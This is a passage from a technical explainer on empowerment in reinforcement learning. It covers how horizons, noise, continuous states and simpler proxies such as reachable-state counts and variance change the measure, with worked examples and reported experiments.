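The middle expression is the information an observer would have about the skill if they also knew the stopping time. Knowing the stopping time can't reduce that information, so the first inequality holds. This inequality is an instance of the convexity of mutual information in the channel, a standard result that Ji and colleagues restate. The second inequality holds because no set of skills can do better at time $t$ than the best set for that time. The random-stopping value is therefore at most the corresponding weighted average of fixed-horizon values.

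Empowerment can be far lower with a random stopping time than with a fixed number of steps. Suppose an agent in a hallway enters one of two rooms and then has to switch rooms at every step. For any fixed number of steps, it can choose which room it will end up in, so its empowerment is 1 bit. With a random stopping time and $\gamma=0.5$, the value is only 0.04 bits, because an agent found in room 1 could have chosen room 1 and stopped after an odd number of steps, or chosen room 2 and stopped after an even number. With $\gamma=0.95$, odd and even durations are almost equally likely, and the value drops to about 0.0005 bits.

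The table compares the measures in bits. The average over horizons uses the same weights as the random stopping time, with $\gamma=0.5$. The trajectory column covers two or more steps.

| World | Average over horizons | Random stopping time | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms leading to one courtyard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Two rooms with forced switching | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Each room leads to its own garden | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
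| Either garden open from both rooms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Both remedies give the funnel some credit, because they count the moment when the agent is in one of the four rooms. But neither can distinguish the two worlds with gardens, because they count the agent's choice of room and its choice of garden at different times. Only the trajectory shows that the agent can combine the two choices freely.

Schneider and colleagues also keep the original fixed action sequences, while skills can react to feedback. In a noisy world, the random-stopping value can therefore exceed an average of open-loop values, but not the average of the closed-loop values $C_t$.

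The sum suits a designer who wants a score that separates states at many time scales. A random stopping time is better when the agent will have to stop at an unpredictable moment, and it is still the capacity of a single channel, so the result is a number of bits that the agent's choice can carry. The agent that keeps switching rooms has little control over where it will be when it has to stop, so its low value is correct in that case.

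### Discounting what the agent collects

A discount factor can also apply to the empowerment an agent collects as it moves from state to state. This discount affects how much the agent values high empowerment now compared with later, but leaves the horizon inside each empowerment calculation unchanged. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that in one simple world, neither this discount nor the horizon can make an empowerment-seeking agent gather an important piece of information.

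The world is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the machine's display off from then on. Playing keeps the display on and lets the agent control a digit on the display. After that, the agent alternates between observing the display and observing the alarm.

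The empowerment calculation uses a fixed sequence of $n$ actions and only the last observation. If the agent chose to play, the value is 1 bit when that observation comes from the display and 0 when it comes from the alarm, which the agent can't influence. If the agent chose to inspect, the value is always 0 after the start. Adding one step to the horizon only swaps the moments that score 1 with those that score 0.

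Suppose the agent inspects with probability $q$. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on its behaviour, the expected discounted total is

$$(1-q)\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\ \text{ for odd } n,\qquad (1-q)\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\ \text{ for even } n.$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, the fractions are 9.7 and 9.3. Both are positive for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so the total is highest when $q=0$. For every fixed horizon and every such discount factor, the policies that maximise collected empowerment are exactly those that never inspect. The same is true of the long-run average, which is $(1-q)/2$ bits per step.

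Because the result holds for each $n$ separately, it also holds for a weighted sum over horizons such as discounted empowerment. The theorem doesn't cover calculations that let the agent react or that use more than the last observation. It also concerns what the agent learns, and Salge and colleagues say they did not design empowerment to encourage exploration. Still, it shows that neither more patience nor a longer horizon would be enough to make the agent inspect the alarm.

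### The cost of a long horizon

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* notes that when outcomes are random, $n$ is limited in practice because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with it. With five actions, there are about 9.8 million sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty.

When nothing is random, a program can expand the set of reachable states one step at a time instead of trying every action sequence. This also gives the counts for all shorter horizons, so discounted empowerment takes little more computation than the value for the longest horizon alone. A 32-step map of a grid world can therefore be practical even though five actions allow more than $10^{22}$ sequences of that length.

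In noisy worlds, empowerment usually has to be approximated. The "impoverished empowerment" method can reduce the computation by building action sequences in stages and keeping only some of them. If each stage is five steps long and the method keeps ten sequences from the first stage, it examines 3,125 sequences in the first stage and 31,250 in the second, compared with 9.8 million for a full ten-step search.

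The method may discard the only sequence that would have led somewhere useful later. When nothing is random, a cell next to the only door counts the same as any other cell, so the method may drop the sequence that leads there. Restricting the agent to a subset of its sequences can never raise the capacity, so an exact calculation on the remaining sequences gives a lower limit on the true value. Salge and colleagues observe that a little noise helps with the selection. Noise makes the outcomes of sequences that end close together overlap, so the method tends to keep sequences that end further apart.

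In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv group action sequences into "strategies" if the sets of states that could follow them overlap. They define "soft-horizon empowerment" by combining these groups with a method for predicting future usefulness, and apply it to Sokoban and Pac-Man. Unlike a plain count of endpoints, this grouping takes account of where a sequence could lead after it ends.

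With a random stopping time, the capacity is hard to compute because the inputs are policies. Ji and colleagues note that there can be as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. For a 5 by 5 grid with five actions, that is about $3\times10^{17}$. Instead of using them all, they generated 500 random reward functions for each starting state, found the best policy for each function and calculated the capacity using only those policies, which again gives a lower limit.

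The trajectory measure's recursive formula avoids both problems. For continuous actions, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the whole action sequence as a small disturbance and keeps only its linear effect on the final state. Each extra step adds a few columns to a matrix, so the problem grows in proportion to the horizon. The approximation is reliable only when the actions are small enough for their effects to be nearly linear.

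## What is measured when states are continuous?

A robot arm, a bicycle or a pendulum can have any position and speed within a range, so it can usually reach infinitely many states, and the logarithm of their number is infinite too.

Suppose an agent can set a slider anywhere on a 1-metre track with perfect accuracy, and an observer can read its position just as accurately. The agent can choose among ten positions, a million, or any other number $k$. Choosing among $k$ positions gives $\log_2 k$ bits, so empowerment has no upper limit. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can be unbounded even when the reachable states are so close together that choosing between them makes almost no difference to the agent's reward.

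Giving the agent a finite list of actions makes empowerment finite but not useful. Jung and colleagues point out that in simulations without noise, different actions usually lead to at least slightly different states, so every action sequence counts as a separate option. With five actions and three steps, nearly every state would score $\log_2 125 = 6.97$ bits.

One remedy is to divide the track into cells. Cells of 1 cm give the agent 100 settings, or 6.64 bits, and cells of 5 mm give it 200, or 7.64 bits. Halving the cell size adds 1 bit here, and $d$ bits in $d$ dimensions. Cell edges can also create artificial differences in empowerment. An agent that can move the slider by at most 2 mm has no empowerment in the middle of a 1 cm cell and 1 bit near an edge, although the track is the same everywhere.

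Noise also limits the resolution, but without the sharp boundaries that cells have. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) use the term "ε-resolution empowerment" for a value calculated with a stated cell size or noise level. They require anyone comparing two systems to report the resolution and use the same one for both.

### One direction with Gaussian noise

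Suppose the final position is $S = gA + Z$, where $A$ is the action, the gain $g$ is how far one unit of action moves the state, and $Z$ is Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with mean zero and variance $N$. The calculation limits the action's power, meaning its average squared size, to $P$. Without this limit, the capacity would be infinite even with noise, because the agent could choose actions so far apart that their outcomes could always be told apart despite the noise.

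Continuous variables have their own version of entropy, differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral:

$$h(S) = -\int p(s)\log_2 p(s)\,ds.$$

It can be negative, and it changes with the unit of measurement. The difference between two differential entropies has neither problem when it is a mutual information:

$$I(A;S) = h(S) - h(S\mid A) = h(S) - h(Z).$$

The noise has differential entropy $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e N)$. The final position has a variance of at most $g^2P+N$, and a Gaussian has the highest differential entropy of any distribution with a given variance. The agent can make the final position Gaussian by choosing its actions from a Gaussian distribution. The empowerment is therefore

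$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e(g^2P+N)\big) - \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e N) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{g^2P}{N}\right).$$

If the signal power $g^2P$ is 15 times the noise power $N$, the empowerment is $\tfrac12\log_2 16 = 2$ bits. The final position then has 16 times the variance of the noise, so its standard deviation is 4 times as large. This ratio of standard deviations is the effective number of futures.

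As with other noisy channels, an agent with four effective futures can't choose among four outcomes without error. If it used the same average power to aim at one of four equally spaced positions, an observer who guessed the position nearest the observed state would be wrong about 6% of the time.

Halving the noise's standard deviation divides the noise power by four. The table compares this with halving each cell of a grid that starts with four cells.

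| Noise standard deviation | Signal power ÷ noise power | Gaussian channel (bits) | Grid with cells halved each time (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 60 | 2.97 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 240 | 3.96 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 960 | 4.95 | 5 |

Halving the noise amplitude adds slightly less than 1 bit when the signal is much stronger than the noise, but far less when the noise is stronger. For example, a halving that raises the signal-to-noise power ratio from 0.1 to 0.4 raises empowerment only from 0.07 to 0.24 bits.

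### Sharing power among several directions

Most physical systems have several state variables, such as an angle and a speed, and each action in a sequence can affect all of them. The usual approach is the linear approximation that *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also uses, in which small actions shift the end of the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing:

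$$S = \bar s + FA + Z.$$

Here $\bar s$ is the final state without any action, $A$ lists every action in the sequence, and each entry of the matrix $F$ gives the effect of one action on one state variable. A program can find $F$ by multiplying the derivatives of successive steps.

Every matrix is a combination of a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions and another rotation. The stretch factors $\sigma_i$ are its singular values. Rotations don't change mutual information, and they don't change noise that is equally strong in every direction. The problem therefore splits into separate one-dimensional channels with gains $\sigma_i$, which share the available power:

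$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p_i\ge0,\ \sum_i p_i=P}\ \sum_i\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i^2p_i}{N}\right).$$

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) and *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) write this formula without the square on $\sigma_i$, which is correct only if $\sigma_i$ stands for the squared singular value.

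Each bit of power should go where it adds the most information. In direction $i$, extra power adds information at a rate proportional to $1/(p_i+N/\sigma_i^2)$. At the maximum, this rate is the same for every direction in use, so there is some level $\mu$ for which

$$p_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \mu-\frac{N}{\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

Engineers call this water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. The height of the floor is $N/\sigma_i^2$, the depth of the water is $p_i$ and the level of its surface is $\mu$. A direction that the agent can barely influence has a high floor and may stay dry, which means $p_i = 0$.

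Suppose the noise power is 1 and the agent has a gain of 2 in one direction and 1 in the other. The floors are at 0.25 and 1, so the first 0.75 units of power all go to the stronger direction. With 2.75 units in total, the surface is at 2, and the directions get 1.75 and 1. The empowerment is $\tfrac12\log_2 8+\tfrac12\log_2 2 = 2$ bits. Splitting the power equally would give 1.97 bits, and putting it all into the stronger direction would give 1.79.

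The last column of the table is for a different state, where the agent has a gain of 3 in one direction and no influence in the other.

| Total power | Power to stronger direction | Power to weaker direction | Gains 2 and 1 (bits) | Gains 3 and 0 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.48 |
| 2.75 | 1.75 | 1 | 2 | 2.34 |
| 6.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 3 | 2.97 |
| 14.75 | 7.75 | 7 | 4 | 3.53 |

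The two states swap order at a power of about 6.4. A weak agent has more empowerment where one direction is very responsive, while a strong agent has more where it can influence both directions. In simulations, this can lead an empowerment-seeking agent with a strong motor to leave a pendulum hanging down. The choice of power limit, like the choice of horizon, can therefore change which state scores higher.

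### A volume measured in units of noise

The same result can be written with covariance matrices, which describe how far and in which directions a cloud of points spreads:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_S}{\det\Sigma_Z}.$$

$\Sigma_S$ is the covariance of the final state under the best distribution of actions, and $\Sigma_Z$ is the covariance of the noise. The square root of a covariance matrix's determinant is proportional to the volume of the cloud of states it describes, so $2^{\mathcal{E}}$ is the ratio of the volume of the cloud of final states to the volume of the cloud that noise alone would produce. In the 2-bit example, the final state has variances of 8 and 2 in the two directions, so its cloud has $\sqrt{16}=4$ times the area of the noise cloud. Continuous empowerment is therefore the logarithm of a volume of distinguishable futures, counted in regions the size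 of the noise cloud instead of individual points.

The noise also determines how changes in different state variables compare. A pendulum's angle is measured in radians and its angular velocity in radians per second, and physics doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Jung and colleagues gave both variables noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a difference of 0.1 radians counts as much as a difference of 0.1 radians per second.

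*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) leaves out $\Sigma_Z$ and maximises only the logarithm of the volume of final states. If the noise is the same everywhere, this shifts every value by the same constant, so the ranking of states doesn't change. But the result is no longer in bits, and measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would change it.

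### Pendulums, bicycles and acrobots

After a small push, gravity pulls a hanging pendulum back towards its resting position but makes an upright one fall further. With a 1 kg weight on the end of a 1-metre rod, a brief push changes the angle half a second later by 2.3 times as much when the pendulum is upright as when it is hanging. If only the final angle counts and the noise is small, half-second empowerment is about 0.7 bits higher at the top than at the bottom. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) presents a faster approximation for continuous actions and also reports the highest empowerment when the pendulum is upright and still.

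Jung and colleagues tested empowerment-seeking agents on three control tasks. They estimated each empowerment value by combining the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with random samples of noisy outcomes. The agents knew the physics of their simulated worlds but received no reward.

The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it directly. The agent looked only three steps ahead, but it swung the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top, and then kept it balanced. The agent behaved almost exactly like a controller optimised for this goal.

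In the bicycle task, the agent could shift its weight and turn the handlebar, and the bicycle fell if it leaned more than 12 degrees. Empowerment is zero after a fall, as it is for a dead agent. The agent kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and in many of the runs where it fell, no controller could have prevented the fall.

The acrobot is a double pendulum that resembles a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there. Two of the agent's three actions applied full torque, one in each direction. The researchers took the third, a "balance" action, from a controller designed for the handstand. Far from the handstand, this action mostly duplicates one of the other two. It has a distinct effect only near the handstand, so it may have raised empowerment there as well as helping the agent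 to balance.

Tiomkin and colleagues used the linear approximation and water-filling to balance a double pendulum upright, with the same motor arrangement but no ready-made balance action. Their agent also balanced a pole on a moving cart and swung up a single pendulum in about 13 seconds, using a motor that could supply only about a tenth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The calculated empowerment converged as they shortened the simulation's time steps, so it didn't depend much on their exact length.

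None of these tasks needed a reward, but the designers still had to make choices that affected the outcome. Jung and colleagues looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour, and chose the noise for each task by trial and error. Too little noise makes every action sequence seem to have its own outcome, while too much makes all the outcomes seem alike. The tasks also suited empowerment, because the most controllable state was the one a designer would want. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an agent seeking empowerment would not hold the pendulum at an arbitrary slanted angle.

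In another experiment, an agent learned the pendulum's physics as it went along and settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard method that learns from rewards, took 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, but did somewhat better in the end. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of empowerment, because the empowerment-seeking agent's model generalised between nearby states, while RMAX had to learn about each grid cell separately.

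Chung and colleagues combined empowerment with a sparse reward, which the agent received only when the pendulum was within 0.1 radians of upright. Their planners simulate many action sequences, carry out the first action of the best one, and then plan again. They calculate empowerment around the planned path instead of the path the system would follow if left alone. The table shows how much of the time one of the four planners kept each system upright after an initial swing-up period.

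| Task | Empowerment alone | Empowerment and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 59% | 100% |
| Pole on a cart | 76% | 99% |
| Double pendulum | 3% | 46% |

With the reward alone, every planner failed at every task, because random plans almost never reached the top. With both reward and empowerment, one planner kept the double pendulum upright 86% of the time, but two others never balanced it. Empowerment seems to help here mainly by bringing the system to states where the reward can guide the planner.

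The researchers also dropped a simulated one-legged hopping robot to the ground. With empowerment as its only objective, it got up and stayed in a crouch, which was more controllable than standing straight. They report that results depend heavily on the horizon and that a longer horizon doesn't always work better.

### Leaving out the noise

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, propose a definition for continuous worlds where nothing is random. The empowerment of a state $x$ over a time $T$ is the largest differential entropy that the agent can give its final state:

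$$\mathcal{E}_T(x) = \max_{p(u)} h\big(X(T)\mid X(0)=x\big) = \log\lambda\big(R_T(x)\big).$$

Here $u$ is a whole course of action, $R_T(x)$ is the set of final states the agent can reach without a collision, and $\lambda$ is the volume of that set. The second equality holds because the uniform distribution has the highest differential entropy of any distribution on a bounded region, and that entropy equals the logarithm of the region's volume.

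To justify the definition, Daubt and Redder add a little Gaussian noise $Z$ of the same size in every state. The capacity is then the maximum of $h(X(T)+Z)$ minus $h(Z)$. Since $h(Z)$ is the same everywhere, subtracting it shifts every value equally and can't change which state scores highest. Their formula also replaces $h(X(T)+Z)$ with $h(X(T))$, which is a good approximation only if the noise is small compared with the reachable set in every direction.

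Suppose an agent in one place can vary its position with a standard deviation of up to 10 cm lengthways but only 0.1 cm sideways. In a second place, the limit is 2 cm in both directions. The second place has four times the area, so its differential entropy is 2 bits higher. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 cm, the second place also has about 2 bits more capacity, at 15.3 bits against 13.3. But when the noise is 1 cm, the first place has the higher capacity, at 3.34 bits against 2.32. The noise now hides the agent's sideways movements, but the agent can still choose among many positions lengthways.

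The argument also fails when noise differs between states. If gusts of wind double a drone's noise in all three dimensions, its empowerment falls by about 3 bits, provided the noise is still small, but the volume it can reach without noise stays the same. And if an agent in a two-dimensional space can move only along a rail, the area it can reach is zero, so the logarithm of that area is minus infinity whether the rail is 1 metre long or 10. With noise, the capacity would be finite and higher on the longer rail.

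Daubt and Redder use the measure to train agents to navigate safely. They multiply the reward for approaching a target by $\log(c\lambda)$, where $c$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. An additive constant doesn't affect which state has the highest empowerment, but it does matter once the value multiplies another reward. When noise is small, the capacity in $d$ dimensions is approximately

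$$\log_2\lambda-\tfrac d2\log_2(2\pi eN),$$

so $c$ plays the same role as a noise level. A smaller $c$ corresponds to more noise and makes the agent more cautious. Although the definition leaves out noise, the designer still has to choose something equivalent to a resolution.

The program estimates the volume by simulating a sample of trajectories, drawing a boundary around their endpoints, and subtracting the regions where trajectories ended in collisions. A drone flying fast towards a wall therefore scores lower than one hovering in the same place. Daubt and Redder suggest setting the horizon to the time the system needs to stop from full speed. If the horizon is too long, every sampled trajectory may hit something.

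In a simulated maze, an agent with the ordinary reward took a short, narrow route and often collided with the walls, while the agent trained with C-STEP took a longer, wider one. Daubt and Redder also tested drones on 100 maps with randomly placed obstacles.

| Training | Successful flights | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 82% | 6.56 s |
| C-STEP, $c=10$ | 89% | 6.91 s |
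| C-STEP, $c=1$ | 92% | 7.77 s |
| C-STEP, $c=0.5$ | 99% | 7.63 s |

With $c=1$, the drone spent 73% less time within 10 cm of an obstacle. The ordinary agent's only incentive to avoid walls was that a collision ended the run. Daubt and Redder didn't compare C-STEP with a simple penalty for flying too close to walls or with other safety methods, so the improvement may not depend on measuring empowerment.

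## When does it disagree with a count of reachable states?

Empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states when outcomes are certain, the agent can tell the final states apart, and both are measured at the same moment. If any of these conditions fails, a place with more reachable states can have less empowerment.

When only the first condition fails, the count can be too high but never too low. If the agent can reach $k$ states, the excess is

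$$\log_2 k-\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\big[\log_2 k-H(S_n)\big]+H(S_n\mid A),$$

where $A$ is the whole action sequence, and both entropies are for an agent that starts at $s$ and follows the maximising distribution. Neither part can be negative. The bracket is positive if that distribution makes some states likelier than others, and the last term is the noise that remains once the actions are known. Take the two-button panel where A always leads to room 1 and B leads to either room. The count gives 1 bit and the capacity is 0.322 bits. Unequal probabilities account for 0.278 bits of the excess and noise for 0.4.

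Both parts are zero only if every reachable state has some action sequence that is certain to lead there. Other actions can still be random. If the reliable four-button panel had a fifth button that picked one of the four rooms at random, the count and the empowerment would stay the same.

### More rooms, less control

Suppose one panel has two buttons, each of which always leads to its own room. Another has three buttons, each of which leads to its own room with probability 0.6 and to each of the other two with probability 0.2. The count favours the second panel by 3 to 2. The first panel's empowerment is 1 bit, and the second's is

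$$\log_2 3-\big(-0.6\log_2 0.6-2\times0.2\log_2 0.2\big)=1.585-1.371=0.214\text{ bits}.$$

That is equivalent to 1.16 futures. The three-button panel gives more empowerment than the other only if its buttons work at least about 90% of the time. Adding rooms can also make up for unreliability, but it takes many. If every button works 60% of the time and the misses are split equally among the other rooms, the agent needs ten rooms to have more empowerment than it gets from two rooms whose buttons always work.

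Ji and colleagues give a similar pair of examples. From one state, the agent can go to either of two targets with certainty. From the other, it can aim at any of three targets, and it reaches the chosen one with probability 23/30 and each of the others with probability 7/60. Empowerment is 1 bit in the state with two targets and 0.568 bits in the state with three. They use these examples to show that empowerment can also rank states differently than the agent's expected rewards would.

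### A million outcomes and one choice

An agent can enter a lottery with a million equally likely results, or walk away. It can reach 1,000,001 states, a number whose base-2 logarithm is 19.93 bits. But the agent has only two actions, so its empowerment can't exceed 1 bit. It equals 1 bit because the final state always shows whether the agent entered.

If an agent has to enter a lottery, it can end up in any of a million states, but its empowerment is zero. A hallway with three ordinary doors leads to only three states but offers 1.585 bits of empowerment. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore choose the hallway, while one that counts reachable states would choose the lottery, which has more than 300,000 times as many.

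### Differences the agent can't see

With the pushable box, empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. At the best position near the box, five-step empowerment is 7.79 bits if the sensor reports the box and 5.93 bits if it doesn't. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent's actions can produce the same world states in both cases. Sensing the box lets the agent tell more of those states apart.

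This can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a wall near the box keeps the agent out of one of the 61 cells it could otherwise reach. The agent can still produce far more than 61 combinations by pushing the box, so the count of world states is higher here than on open ground. But if the agent has no sensor for the box, its empowerment is 5.91 bits here and 5.93 bits on open ground.

Csaky describes two ways to gain control over observations. One is to reach more of the relevant world states, and the other is to improve the sensor so that its readings distinguish more of them. Salge and colleagues report an experiment on the second. The agent moves on an open grid around a source of a marker substance, and its reading shows which of its sensors detects the highest concentration. The researchers arranged the sensors to maximize four-step empowerment, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly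 varies designs and keeps the best.

When the agent started at the source, the sensors settled around the source. When it started several cells away, many of them clustered around the source's position. When it started even further away, the cluster became a line that mostly registered direction. The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps from any starting point, so counting reachable cells gives no reason to prefer one sensor arrangement to another.

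Counting distinct sensor readings instead of world states removes this disagreement in a world without noise. It doesn't help with the lottery, because the million results may all give different readings.

### States along the way

A count can also be misleading when it includes states reached at different times. Suppose an agent starts in the hallway and has to move at every step between it and the four rooms behind the panel. The agent can be in five different states within two steps, but its two-step empowerment is zero because it always ends in the hallway. An agent that can only turn a lamp on or off has fewer reachable states, two, but more empowerment, 1 bit.

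Counting only the states possible after exactly two steps would give one state for the first agent and two for the second, which agrees with empowerment. If the agent can wait without changing anything, this count is the same as the count of states reachable within two steps.

### Counting only what the agent can reach reliably

A natural fix is to count a state only if some action sequence reaches it with at least a threshold probability. A threshold of 0.75 works for the first pair of panels because it excludes all three unreliable rooms and keeps both rooms that the agent can reach with certainty.

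The threshold has to be above one half. Suppose an agent has a single button that leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. The agent has no control, but both rooms would count as reachable at a threshold of 0.5. Above one half, each action can make at most one state count, so each counted state needs its own action.

A high count then guarantees some empowerment, because Fano's inequality sets the minimum capacity an agent needs to hit its targets that often. For example, four states at a threshold of 0.9 guarantee 1.373 bits. High empowerment doesn't guarantee a high count, though. An agent in a ring of 1,024 rooms might have a button for each room that leads to that room or the next with equal probability. Its empowerment is $10-1=9$ bits, but it can't reach any room with a probability above one half, so the count is zero. The count can also jump when empowerment hardly changes.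 If the four buttons' reliability rises from 0.899 to 0.901, a count with a threshold of 0.9 goes from zero to four.

Weighting the states avoids the jumps. Each state can count in proportion to the highest probability with which the agent can bring it about:

$$K=\sum_{s'}\max_a p(s'\mid a).$$

This is closely related to individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure of how well an agent can attain each of a set of possible goals. The version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study raises the probability of attaining each goal to a power $\zeta$, sums the results and takes the logarithm. If every outcome of a single action is a goal and the agent always picks the best action for its goal, setting $\zeta=1$ gives $\log_2K$.

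The weighted count $K$ never underestimates empowerment. Capacity is the radius of the smallest ball around the outcome distributions, measured by divergence from its centre. Let $q(s')=\max_a p(s'\mid a)/K$ be the centre of a ball. No action makes any outcome more than $K$ times as likely as $q$ does, so every divergence from $q$ is at most $\log_2K$. The smallest radius can't exceed this, so $\mathcal{E}_n(s)\le\log_2K$.

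The table compares the repairs. Its last column is the effective number of futures, 2 raised to the empowerment.

| Situation | Reachable states | Reachable with probability 0.75 or more | Weighted count $K$ | Effective number of futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain rooms | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three rooms, each hit 60% of the time | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.16 |
| Three targets of Ji and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.48 |
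| Optional lottery | 1,000,001 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Compulsory lottery | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four buttons, own room or the next | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The weighted count is correct for both lotteries, but it still ranks the three targets above the two certain rooms. On the 50,000 random panels that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated, $\log_2K$ averaged 1.228 bits, compared with an average capacity of 0.585 bits and the 2.32 bits that a plain count gives every panel.

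Heitzig and Potham require $\zeta$ to be greater than 1, so that states the agent can reach reliably count for more. Any value above about 1.53 ranks the two certain rooms above the three targets. But with $\zeta=2$, the lottery's million results together add only a millionth to the total, which therefore barely reflects the agent's choice between entering and walking away. The own-or-next panel also drops to a weighted count of 1, the same as if its buttons did nothing. No single weight on separate states can fix this, because in these cases the agent controls which group of states it reaches.

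### Spread as a stand-in for control

Researchers who build assistants have used simpler measures, partly because capacity takes a lot of computation. They want the assistant to help someone whose goal is unknown, by increasing the number of things that person could do.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a helper trained to increase the choices of another agent, the leader. Their "discrete choice" is the number of states that the leader's own behaviour reaches with positive probability, which they note ignores how likely each state is. Their "entropic choice" is the entropy of the leader's final state, which a helper can estimate by watching the leader, without a simulator or a list of the leader's possible actions.

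Unlike empowerment, entropic choice doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains once the leader's actions are known, so it counts noise as choice. A leader forced to enter the lottery has an entropic choice of 19.93 bits. A helper could also raise the score by pouring oil on the floor, if this made the leader's position less predictable.

A helper rewarded for variety could behave erratically, so Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the leader's entropy given the helper's actions. This removes the helper's own randomness, but it doesn't remove randomness from the environment, such as a slippery floor.

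They state that entropic choice equals empowerment when outcomes are certain. That is true of effective empowerment but not of potential empowerment. On the reliable four-button panel, potential empowerment is 2 bits even for an agent that always presses button 1.

In one of their grid worlds, the leader can get an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that holds a door open. Across their environments, helpers trained to increase the leader's choice performed about as well as helpers trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. But the grid worlds add no noise to the leader's moves, so they don't test cases where higher entropy doesn't mean more control.

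Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the variance of sampled final states. They say this relies on noise being the same everywhere and weak compared with the effects of the actions. Under those conditions, spread is a reasonable guide to empowerment. Daubt and Redder rely on the same idea when they replace capacity with the entropy of the final state.

Du and colleagues tested the variance substitute in a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person. Only an assistant could move the blocks, and it didn't know where the person wanted to go. The researchers compared variance with the logarithm of the number of distinct final states in 1,000 sampled trajectories, and ran 100 trials for each arrangement.

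| Person's starting position | Measure | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Logarithm of the count | 100% | 5.24 |
| Corner | Variance | 99% | 8.79 |
| Centre | Logarithm of the count | 100% | 4.80 |
| Centre | Variance | 100% | 6.71 |

The variance version occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. Still, when people steered a simulated lunar lander in a study, an assistant trained with this version significantly increased their success rate. On a pendulum, variance was highest in the upright position, where empowerment is also highest.

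Even without noise, variance can rank places wrongly, because it reflects how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose an agent can put a slider at either end of a 1-metre track but nowhere in between. If it picks each end half the time, the variance is 0.25 square metres. An agent that picks equally often among 100 evenly spaced positions on the same track has a variance of about 0.085. The first agent has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 6.64 bits.

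### Rewarding spread for its own sake

Some theories treat the variety of futures as the goal itself. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to follow as wide a range of paths as it can. At each step it receives

$$\alpha H(A\mid s)+\beta H(S'\mid s,A),$$

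where $S'$ is the next state, and it maximises the discounted sum over its lifetime. The weight $\alpha$ rewards unpredictable actions and $\beta$ rewards unpredictable results.

The second term is the noise that empowerment subtracts, but here it is added. For a single press with both weights equal to 1, the reliable four-button panel scores at most 2 bits, the panel that works 70% of the time at most $2+1.357=3.357$ bits, and the panel that picks a room at random at most 4 bits. Empowerment ranks them in the opposite order, at 2, 0.643 and 0 bits.

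Setting $\beta=0$ removes the reward for noise, but the remaining term counts actions regardless of their results. An agent with 100 buttons that all lead to the same room can score 6.64 bits for one press, although its empowerment is zero. It prefers some states to others only because they offer more actions at later steps. No further variety is possible after death, so agents of both kinds tend to avoid it.

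Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the attraction to noise in an arena of four rooms. In one room, the agent jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever action it chose. Agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time in that room. Far-sighted agents spent less time there, because they needed food to keep moving and couldn't reliably get it in that room.

In another experiment, the agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With $\beta=0$, it left the fence open about half the time. With $\beta=1$, it almost always did, since the pet's wandering added to the variety of states. In an empowerment calculation, opening or closing the fence would count as a choice and the pet's wandering as noise.

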